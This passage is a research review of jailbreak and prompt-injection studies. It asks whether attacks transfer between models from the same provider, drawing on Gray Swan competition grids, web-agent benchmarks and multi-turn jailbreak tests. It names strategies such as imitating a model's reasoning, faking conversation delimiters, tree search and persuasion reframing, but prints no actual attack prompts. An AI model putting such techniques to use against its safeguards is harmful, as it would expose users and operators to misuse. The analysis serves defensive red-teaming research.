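Nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Keeping only the most accurate model from each company left seven models, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, because the best models tended to miss the same questions. Choosing one model per company therefore did not make the panel more independent.

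In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested an informal impression that models from the same provider agree more when they grade text. They fixed their analysis in advance and had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply written rules to emotional-support conversations. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.005 higher between models from the same provider than between models from different providers (95% interval −0.001 to 0.012). The study had no answer key, so it measured whether models gave the same verdicts, not whether those verdicts were correct.

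| Task | Same-company pairs | Extra correlation or kappa within a company |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmarks | 9 of 105 | 0.069 |
| MMLU-Pro | 9 of 105 | 0.022 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 of 36 | 0.047 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 2 of 36 | 0.109 |
| Grading support conversations | 3 of 15 | 0.005 |

The differences are all positive, but a handful of same-company pairs is too few to show how large the effect is. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates correlated at about 0.65 once the influence of extreme values was reduced. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

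The models' own writing may be a better guide to shared errors than the company name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, a sign of shared structure, and corrected for length and character frequencies. Pairs whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after accounting for accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.216, and it fell to about half that when the researchers used stronger models to measure meaning. Still, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for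 equally capable groups.

### Why jailbreaks may follow a different pattern

Error agreement has no exact counterpart for jailbreaks. Two models that both miss a multiple-choice question can still pick different wrong answers, but when both comply with a harmful request, there is no further choice to compare. The correlations that Chen and Kohli report are closer to a comparison of vulnerability profiles because they show whether two models fail on the same items.

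Wrong answers and jailbreaks also have different causes. A wrong answer on a knowledge test often reflects what a model did or didn't learn in pretraining, and companies pretrain on much of the same public text. Refusal comes from each company's own post-training. The company could therefore matter more for jailbreaks than for test questions if it reuses its safety data across models, or less if it changes its safety training with every release.

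Chang and colleagues give some evidence that safety data can affect jailbreak vulnerability more than a shared pretraining run does. Jailbreak profiles correlated 0.256 lower between models from the same pretraining run with different safety data than between models from separate runs with the same data throughout. Two models could therefore share most of their knowledge errors and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

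No published study appears to have applied Kim and colleagues' regression to jailbreaks. The regression in *RefusalBench* covers safety behaviour, but it predicts how often a model refuses, not which prompts two models both answer. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for repeated answers from the same model. The width of that interval shows that a few models give only an imprecise estimate of a company's effect. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code, so the researchers attribute the effect to the company's service more than to the models' weights.

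Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report the closest data on shared safety failures in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models (three of Google's Gemma models, two Llama and two Qwen). The prompts included ordinary requests, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, so this was not mainly a jailbreak test. A judge model labeled at least one model's response harmful for 509 prompts. Of these, 159 drew harmful responses from exactly one model and 18 from all seven, with an average of about three models per prompt.

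Another 43 prompts worked on all three Gemma models and on no others. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that models in a family share failures because they share training data and methods. That may be right, but the Gemma models also gave harmful responses to 5.5% of prompts on average, more than twice the rate of the Llama or Qwen models. Models that fail more often will have more failures that other models don't, whether or not they share a particular weakness. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often equally vulnerable models from different companies fail on the same prompts.

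## Attack competitions: do successful attacks transfer within a provider?

Two public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, collected thousands of successful attacks. The organisers replayed samples of them on other models, which can show whether an attack that works on one Claude model also works on another. The targets were AI agents and most of the attacks were prompt injections, so the results apply only partly to jailbreaks of ordinary chatbots.

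### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute held the first competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, an agent acting as a medical clerk had access to patient records and was not allowed to share one patient's records with another. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

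The four lowest attack success rates (ASRs) all belonged to Claude models, at 1.5% to 2.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 6.7%. Those figures concern how often models break. For transfer, the organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and ran them on the others. Their report, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, concludes that models from the same provider have similar vulnerability patterns, and gives two examples: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Here are the transfer rates for those four models and two from Meta, in per cent:

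| Attacks found on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 24 | 37 | 33 | 43 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 20 | 58 | 38 | 46 | 58 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 16 | 35 | 54 | 44 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | 10 | 21 | 19 | 56 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 25 | 50 |

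The raw rates don't support the conclusion for Claude, because attacks found on either Claude model worked more often on OpenAI's GPT-4o than on the other Claude model. Attacks found on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 24% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% of the time on GPT-4o. Attacks found on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked 25% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36% of the time on GPT-4o.

But the raw rates aren't good evidence against a provider effect either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resists attacks found on any other model better than GPT-4o does, so a low success rate for attacks found on its predecessor may not show whether the two share vulnerabilities. Attacks found on Llama 3.1 405B worked on Llama 3.3 70B 55% of the time, but this isn't good evidence of a family resemblance, because attacks from every other source in the full grid worked on it 48% to 58% of the time.

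### Correcting for strong attacks and weak targets

A raw transfer rate combines the strength of the attacks, the weakness of the target, and any extra success that comes from the two models sharing a provider. Suppose one company makes models A1 and A2, and two other companies make B and C.

| Attacks found on | Success on A2 | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% |

The highest rate is between the two models from the same company, and A1's attacks work much better on A2 than on B. But C's attacks also work 20 points better on A2, because A2 is weaker than B. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves the provider effect:

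(60 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 0

A1's attacks are 10 points stronger than C's, A2 is 20 points weaker than B, and the shared company adds nothing.

With real data, the provider effect depends heavily on which outside models one picks. In one example, A1 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, A2 is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, B is GPT-4o and C is xAI's Grok 2. Attacks that succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 24% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% on GPT-4o. Attacks that succeeded on Grok 2 worked 13% and 21% of the time on the same two models, so the provider effect is (24 − 37) − (13 − 21), or −5 points. If B is Llama 3.3 70B instead, the success rates on B are 48% and 58%, and the provider effect becomes (24 − 48) − (13 − 58), or +21 points.

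It is safer to use the whole grid at once and fit this equation:

transfer rate = constant + strength of the source's attacks + weakness of the target + provider effect, if both come from one company

The full grid has 14 rows and columns, but two models appear twice, with different reasoning settings. Keeping only the standard setting of each leaves 12 models and 132 transfer rates, 28 of which are between models from the same company. The best fit gives a provider effect of 2.8 percentage points, compared with an average transfer rate of 29%. The effect is similar for each company with more than one model, at 2.7 points for Anthropic, 2.9 for OpenAI and 2.4 for Meta.

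Individual pairs vary more. The table compares some of them with the rate that the fitted strength and weakness alone would predict:

| Source and target | Actual rate | Predicted with no provider effect | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 20.5% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 21.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 38% | 32.5% | 5.5 |
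| GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o | 35% | 28.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 37% | 31.7% | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 36% | 29.6% | 6.4 |

The pairs that the organisers named do share slightly more successful attacks than expected, so their conclusion is probably right in direction. But attacks that work on either Claude model exceed their predicted success by more on GPT-4o than on the other Claude model, and a shared provider can't explain that.

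These differences are also close to the sampling error. The benchmark the organisers built from the competition holds at most five attacks per model and scenario, or 220 per model. With 220 attacks, a transfer rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The equation is also crude, because it assumes that strength and weakness are additive. If they multiply instead, the four same-company pairs in the table exceed the prediction by about five to eight points.

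Two models appear twice, at different reasoning settings, and give a reference point for large overlap. Attacks found on o3-mini at its standard setting worked 58% of the time when rerun there and 59% of the time when o3-mini was set to reason for longer. Attacks found at the longer-reasoning setting worked 55% of the time when rerun there and 58% of the time at the standard setting. Attacks on o3-mini therefore transferred between settings about as well as they repeated within one, as one would expect from identical weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less consistent. Attacks found with its reasoning mode off worked 42% of the time when rerun in that mode but only 23% of the time with reasoning on.

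The way attacks were replayed could create a small provider effect even without any shared weakness. Many attacks took several turns, and when the organisers replayed them on a new model, they kept the earlier part of each conversation, including the original model's replies. If models continue more readily from text in their own style, replies from another model by the same provider might make an attack slightly more likely to succeed.

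### The 2026 prompt injection competition

Gray Swan's next large competition, with results published in March 2026, tested only prompt injections hidden in outside content. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers gave each participant a different set of made-up model names and asked vendors to turn off any extra filters, so the results are closer to a test of the models themselves.

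To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the second condition only 23.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks counted as failures on Opus therefore did make it take the harmful action, but its reply revealed this to the user.

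For the transfer test, the organisers drew up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the original 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 without reasoning. Four models that cannot process images skipped the scenarios that needed them. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* they report a steep asymmetry:

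| Attacks found on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The organisers suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit deeper flaws in how models follow instructions. But much the same pattern would appear under a simpler account, in which attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance, like the Rasch model without the element of chance. Any attack that breaks the best-defended model would then break all the others, while most attacks that break the weakest model would fail on the rest.

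Real attacks are less reliable than that, and even those found on Opus did not reach a 100% success rate on any model. But many also failed when rerun on the model they came from, so rates of 44–81% are within the range we would expect from the reruns, which leaves fairly little for a provider effect to explain.

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the organisers' summary for a wider audience, Dziemian (2026) warns that anyone who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. That seems fair for an attacker with several attacks that work on that model, though any one of them could still fail about half the time on some targets. Dziemian also reports that a model's family predicts its robustness much better than its capability does. This indicates that attacks succeed at similar rates on models within a family, but it doesn't show whether the same attacks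 break every member.

### Is there a Claude effect?

The results for Opus contain one hint of a provider effect. Apart from attacks found on Opus itself, only those found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on it 1–5% of the time, even though all three models are fairly hard to break and their attacks worked more than 10% of the time on every other target.

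About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus. At least 22 of these were reruns of attacks originally aimed at Opus, and more than 15 were originally aimed at Sonnet. So over half the attacks that worked on Opus came from the 7% of the collection originally aimed at these two Claude models.

However, the attacks that broke Sonnet may just be stronger. Sonnet was the second-hardest Claude model to break, with an ASR of 1.0% against 0.5% for Opus, and attacks that break hard targets generally transfer better. Claude Haiku 4.5 helps to separate these explanations because it has the same provider but was slightly easier to break, with an ASR of 1.3%. The 143 attacks that broke Haiku succeeded on Opus no more than 10% of the time. If sharing a provider were enough to make attacks transfer, that rate should have been higher.

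This doesn't rule out a modest effect. Haiku's attacks could be weaker than Sonnet's and still work slightly better on Opus than equally strong attacks from other providers' models. Sonnet and Opus might also be more closely related to each other than either is to Haiku. If so, the relevant link would be how Anthropic trained them. The evidence fits a connection specific to Sonnet and Opus at least as well as it fits one among all Claude models.

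The organisers also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and ranked them for three groups of models. The strategy with the highest success rate overall, which imitates a model's own reasoning, was among the top three for OpenAI's models, for Claude and for a mixed group of open models. A second, which fakes the formatting that separates parts of a conversation, was near the top for OpenAI's models and Claude. The open models, which come from four companies, had other weak points. So similar strategies worked on Claude and GPT models, the two families that resisted attacks best. The ranking is rough because one participant can use the same strategy thousands of times.

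### Testing every model on the same attacks

In competitions, people choose what to try on each model, which weakens the results as evidence on transfer. A fixed set of attacks avoids this problem. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar, on existing copies of six popular websites. Each time, they hid one of 35 persuasive messages in the pages, for a total of 630 combinations of task and message. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

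All 630 combinations were tested on each of six models, including two from OpenAI, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 81.2% also worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but only 38.0% of those that worked on GPT-OSS-120B also worked on GPT-5.

Both figures describe the same 65 attacks. GPT-5 fell to 80 of the 630 and GPT-OSS-120B to 171, and 65 worked on both:

65 ÷ 80 = 81.2%
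65 ÷ 171 = 38.0%

The asymmetry therefore comes entirely from the two totals. Calling GPT-5's attacks "stronger" would only restate that GPT-5 failed less often.

When every model faces the same attacks, a correlation can replace the transfer rate, and it is the same in both directions. Korgul and colleagues published enough detail to work it out for all 15 pairs. These are some of them:

| Pair | Attacks that broke each | Broke both | Transfer rate each way | Correlation |
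|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 and 128 | 72 | 90% and 56% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick | 128 and 104 | 81 | 63% and 78% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B | 80 and 171 | 65 | 81% and 38% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 80 and 273 | 71 | 89% and 26% | 0.35 |

The OpenAI pair's correlation of 0.46 ranks sixth of the 15 pairs and equals the average for the 14 pairs from different companies. GPT-5's correlation with Anthropic's model was much higher than its correlation with OpenAI's open model.

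Unequal failure rates limit how high a correlation can go, and the limit is lower for the OpenAI pair. If every attack that broke GPT-5 had also broken the other model, the correlation would have been 0.62 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.76 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing for this doesn't change the result, because the OpenAI pair still falls further short of its maximum than GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do of theirs.

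One pair is limited evidence, particularly as GPT-OSS-120B is an open model and may have had different safety training from GPT-5. The design of the test also raises the correlation between every pair of models, whoever made them. Planted buttons worked about three and a half times as often as planted links, so any two models will tend to fail on the button tasks and pass on the link tasks.

Transfer rates can be a misleading measure of attack strength, as Llama 4 Maverick's results show. Only 17% of the attacks succeeded against it, and those transferred well, at 57% to 78%. By the logic of the competitions, this would make it a robust model whose attacks exploit deep flaws. But it may often have failed to click because it couldn't work out how to do the task. It completed only 22% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5.

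A recent test of jailbreaks proper also gives mixed evidence about OpenAI. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tried 40 jailbreaks found on GPT-OSS-120B against other models. The jailbreaks succeeded 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 90% on GPT-4o mini, and 15% to 17.5% on two Claude models. Because all the attacks came from one model, the effect of a target's similarity to that model can't be separated from the target's general vulnerability. The low rates for Claude could reflect better defences, less similarity to OpenAI's model, or both.

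### Attacks that work across companies

Some attacks work almost regardless of who made the model. To find them, the organisers of both competitions converted successful attacks into vectors and linked those with nearly the same wording into groups. In the 2026 competition, the largest group contained 63 attacks based on one template. The template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. Anthropic had three models in the competition, OpenAI and Amazon had two each, and six other companies had one each, so those nine came from at least five companies. The organisers attribute this to something language models have in common, such as how they learn to follow instructions.

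A group of 19 attacks also covered nine models, but in only three scenarios. Nine people contributed to it, whereas each of the other four groups came from a single participant. Similar attacks found independently by several people are better evidence of a common weakness than repeated attacks by one person, although the participants may all have known the same published tricks.

One template from the 2025 competition suggests the opposite. It succeeded in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. General vulnerability alone can't easily explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall ASR in the competition yet resisted this template better than all three Gemini models. Google's models may well share a weakness to it. But the organisers picked this template to illustrate how widely a template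 can work, and a single example is weak evidence about the typical attack.

Models can have both general and company-specific weaknesses. For example, a template that breaks models from five companies can still work best on one company's models. General weaknesses matter more to a defender here, because testing a fix on only one provider's models would leave out most of the models the template breaks.

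### Copied attacks and failed reruns

Both competitions let participants who had broken one model try the same attack on the next. The 2026 organisers removed duplicates only within a given model and scenario, so an identical attack could count as one success found on Sonnet and another found on Opus. Such an attack would almost certainly transfer between the two, because it had already worked on both. The organisers acknowledge that adapting attacks in this way may have inflated the transfer rates.

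Copying probably raises transfer rates between all models, and because model names were hidden, participants could not easily deliberately copy attacks between models from the same company. But copying also makes the attacks less independent. In 2026 the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the 44 attacks found on Opus could reflect the habits of a few skilled people. Even if all 44 were independent, a transfer rate near 50% would have a standard error of 7.5 percentage points.

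Attacks also often fail when rerun on the model they came from. In the 2025 grid, the share that worked again ranged from 31% to 60% across models, with OpenAI's o1 the lowest. Attacks from o1 did better on several other models, including o3-mini (51%) and Llama 3.3 70B (54%). Many of them probably had only a modest chance of working on o1 and succeeded once by chance, so the higher rates are weak evidence that the other models are more vulnerable to these attacks than o1 is.

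Chance successes tend to hide a provider effect, because if an attack worked on one Claude model by luck, there is no particular reason to expect it to work on another. In the 2026 transfer test, the organisers ran each attack only once per model, so the success rate of any single attack is unknown. They recommend several runs in future.

Some attacks recorded as successes in 2025 satisfied the automatic judges without breaking the rule in question. For example, participants got an agent that was forbidden to write French to repeat a word that French and English share. The organisers applied a stricter judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark, which should have removed many of these false successes.

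Dziemian announced plans for quarterly rounds with new scenarios and current models. Newer models are badly needed, since the newest Claude model in either grid is Opus 4.5. To test the provider effect more directly, researchers could collect attacks by different people on several models from each company, remove duplicates within and across models, and run every attack on every model perhaps 20 times. They could then compare full vulnerability profiles instead of inferring them from single successes.

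## Tests of several models from one provider

A few studies have run the same attack methods against several models from one company. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for similarity, reporting that models in the same family tend to have the same weaknesses.

### Profiles by type of harm

Nihal and colleagues had an attacker model hold short conversations with 12 target models in five styles, such as a hypothetical scenario or a personal story. They used 300 harmful requests, 30 for each of ten kinds of harm. Each model therefore has a profile of 50 success rates, one for each combination of style and harm.

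The profiles of the GPT models correlated at about 0.9. Three Gemini models had nearly identical profiles for disinformation, privacy and sexual content. The two sizes of Llama 2 also had similar profiles, but Llama 3 was more vulnerable than either. Nihal and colleagues attribute the similarities to shared designs, safety data and training methods.

The sample is small. The GPT family consists of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the 0.9 correlation comes from a single pair. More importantly, the discussion of families includes no correlation for pairs from different companies. Some kinds of harm are harder to elicit from almost any model, so a GPT model and a Gemini model might also correlate at 0.8 or 0.9.

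The most effective style against each model is a rough way to compare vulnerabilities across companies. Over all 300 requests, information-seeking conversations worked best on both GPT models, but they also worked best on Claude 3 Haiku. A different style worked best on each of the three Gemini models. Hypothetical scenarios worked best on both Llama 2 models and on the newer Llama, so the newer model may differ from Llama 2 more in how often jailbreaks succeed than in which styles work on it.

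However, these rankings are not very stable. The technical style was the most effective against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the full set, at 71%, but among the least effective on a separate set of 50 requests, at 42%. Each of the 50 rates in a profile is based on only 30 requests, so a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### Three Anthropic models on 7,826 requests

A much larger test found clear differences between Anthropic models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is not affiliated with Anthropic.

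All three models were tested with two jailbreak methods. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and refines the rest based on the target's replies. In persuasion, the attacker reframes the request once, with no feedback. Each method was tried once per request, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model.

A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. Attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the differences.

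Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 has the higher jailbreak rate depends on how many judges must find a response harmful. If one were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the higher rate, at 10.39% against 9.91%. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1 would, at 4.11% against 1.37%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. The Gemini judge confirmed only 20% of the responses it saw, against 58% to 67% for each of the others, so most responses could count as jailbreaks only if the other four judges all agreed.

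The study also tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with older, simple disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. These worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each. Both models resist these disguises, but the study doesn't show whether other companies' current models do too.

### Different weak points

The three models' weak points differ more than their overall rates would suggest. Franco's published counts give these ASRs for tree search and persuasion combined:

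| Category of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
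| Advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Across the ten categories, the correlation between the rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is almost exactly zero. It is 0.26 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 0.48 between the two Fable models. Ten categories are too few for precise figures, and the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.2 to 0.85. Still, these correlations look much lower than the 0.9 that Nihal and colleagues reported for their GPT pair, and they suggest that the two Fable models may resemble each other more than either resembles Opus.

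The models differed more sharply by subcategory. Attacks on Opus succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing software exploits, while the rates for both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 had few weak spots but was the most vulnerable of the three to requests for misinformation (21.7%). Franco concludes that the safest model depends on what people will ask of it.

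These results measure overlap by category, not by individual request. The overlap by request is known in only one subcategory, exploit development, where no attack succeeded on either Fable model, so every request that succeeded on Opus failed on both. In other subcategories, only results for individual requests could show whether the same requests succeeded on more than one model. Even those results would not show whether the same prompts work across models, because tree search writes new prompts for each target.

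The study also includes no models from other companies. Three Anthropic models can differ a great deal, but three models from three companies might differ even more, so a provider effect could still exist.

### Attempts that got no answer

Some of the gaps between the models come from how often they replied at all. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so it always counts as a failed attack. The ASR is therefore a product:

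ASR = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts

For tree search, the product is about 0.84 × 10.1% = 8.5% for Opus and 0.52 × 9.7% = 5.0% for Fable 5. Nearly all of Fable 5's advantage over Opus comes from the first factor. The results for persuasion are different:

| Attack | Attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | All | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
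| Tree search | Answered only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | All | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion | Answered only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Excluding unanswered attempts brings the three models' rates close together on tree search but not on persuasion, where Fable 5.1's rate is still nearly 14 times Fable 5's. Franco interprets this as evidence that the models differ in their resistance to reframed requests but not to search.

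That may be right, but each model's rate covers only the attempts it answered, so the three rates describe different sets of requests. If Fable 5 left the most blatant attempts unanswered, the ones it answered were probably subtler than those Opus answered. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that all three models answered.

It is also unclear why some replies were empty. If a filter around the model blocked them, the rate among answered attempts better measures the model itself. If the model chose to return nothing, an empty reply is a refusal, and excluding it understates the model's resistance. In either case, an attacker who uses the service faces the rate across all attempts.

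### A change of attacker

Fable 5.1 arrived some months after the first round of tests, and by then Franco had switched to a newer attacker model. Both attackers were Qwen models altered to stop them refusing. The older one had 32 billion parameters and the newer one 27 billion. If the newer attacker is better, it could make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is.

Franco gives two reasons to doubt that a better attacker explains everything. A better attacker should help with both persuasion and tree search, but the gap between the Fable models is far larger for persuasion. It also shouldn't make a target look safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

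The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the persuasion attack is tried only once and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can improve on a poor first draft. A more skilful writer could therefore raise the persuasion rate much more than the search rate. The fall in the child-safety rate is better evidence of a real change in the model, although it concerns only one category.

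The new round also changed the model that scored replies during tree search. The five judges reviewed only the attempts that the scorer flagged, and they confirmed 93.8% of those in the Fable 5.1 search, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter, in which case it probably missed more real jailbreaks and made Fable 5.1 look safer under tree search.

Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle much of this, but Franco has not done so, and is more confident in the direction of the difference than in its size. The same attacker model tested both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so that comparison doesn't have this problem.

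### Do related models fail on the same requests?

In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured which harmful requests succeed on several models. They imagined an attacker who sends the same request to a group of models and needs only one to comply. Because the attack is optimised separately for each model, the results don't show whether one prompt would work on all of them.

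The most closely related group has two models of the same family and version: LLaVA 1.6 in sizes of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. LLaVA models accept images as well as text. Attacks broke the larger model on 16.7% of requests and the smaller one on 34.3%, and at least one of the two on 38.9%. The share that broke both follows:

16.7% + 34.3% − 38.9% = 12.1%

About 72% of the requests that jailbroke the larger model also jailbroke the smaller one, and 4.6% of all requests jailbroke only the larger model. If the models failed independently, only 5.7% of requests would jailbreak both.

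Xiang and colleagues conclude that even models of the same version have some weaknesses of their own. The evidence is weak, because chance plays a part in whether an attack succeeds. If they had attacked the smaller model twice with freshly made images, some requests would probably have worked only the second time. The 4.6% could therefore reflect luck as well as real differences between the models.

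The same paper has results for groups of four models, some from one family and some from different families. If the models in a group failed independently, the chance that a request breaks at least one would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where each p is one model's ASR. If their failures overlapped completely, the group's rate would equal that of its most vulnerable member. The actual rates fall in between:

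| Group of four models | Most vulnerable member | At least one broken | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | 28.8% | 39.3% | 56.6% |
| Text models from different families | 46.2% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| LLaVA models | 75.2% | 87.6% | 95.1% |
| Image models from different families | 77.7% | 89.1% | 97.6% |

For text models, this supports a family effect. The Llama group's rate is 38% of the way from complete overlap to independence, while the mixed group's is 82% of the way. Both groups faced the same attack method and requests, and both include Llama 3.1 8B. With a second attack method, the figures are 31% for the Llama group and 52% for the mixed group.

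The image models show no such difference. The LLaVA group is 62% of the way to independence and the mixed group 57%. The results may be similar partly because two models in the mixed group, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, build on the same language model, Vicuna.

Pairs of image models give a similar result. With one attack on one set of requests, the failures of the two LLaVA 1.6 models correlate at 0.34. On the same test, the correlations for six pairs of models from different families range from 0.13 to 0.44 and average 0.31. Unequal failure rates limit how high a pair's correlation can be. As a share of that maximum, the LLaVA pair looks somewhat more alike, at 60% against an average of 46% for the mixed pairs, but two of the six mixed pairs have a higher share.

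The Llama results are the best evidence here that related models fail on the same requests more often than unrelated ones. But they cover only one family, and all of the models are small and fairly old. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on several current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### From one generation to the next

A provider's newer model can be much harder to break than its predecessor. In the transfer test from the 2026 prompt injection competition, the same 2,679 injections worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

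The way the organisers chose the injections was slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it can't explain the gap between the two models. Some of the injections came from successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none came from attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers took at most nine per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, it would still have failed on about 36% of the rest, compared with at most 19% for Gemini 3 Pro.

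People had found all of the injections on other models, so the set is a good test of whether Google has fixed known problems but could easily miss weaknesses that are new in Gemini 3 Pro. Searching for new attacks on both models would show whether the overall gap is as large as it appears.

Newer models aren't reliably safer, as Fable 5.1 seems to show. Llama 2 was also much harder to jailbreak than its successors. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, one automated attack succeeded 2.0% of the time on Llama 2 7B, 18.2% on Llama 3 8B and 28.8% on Llama 3.1 8B.

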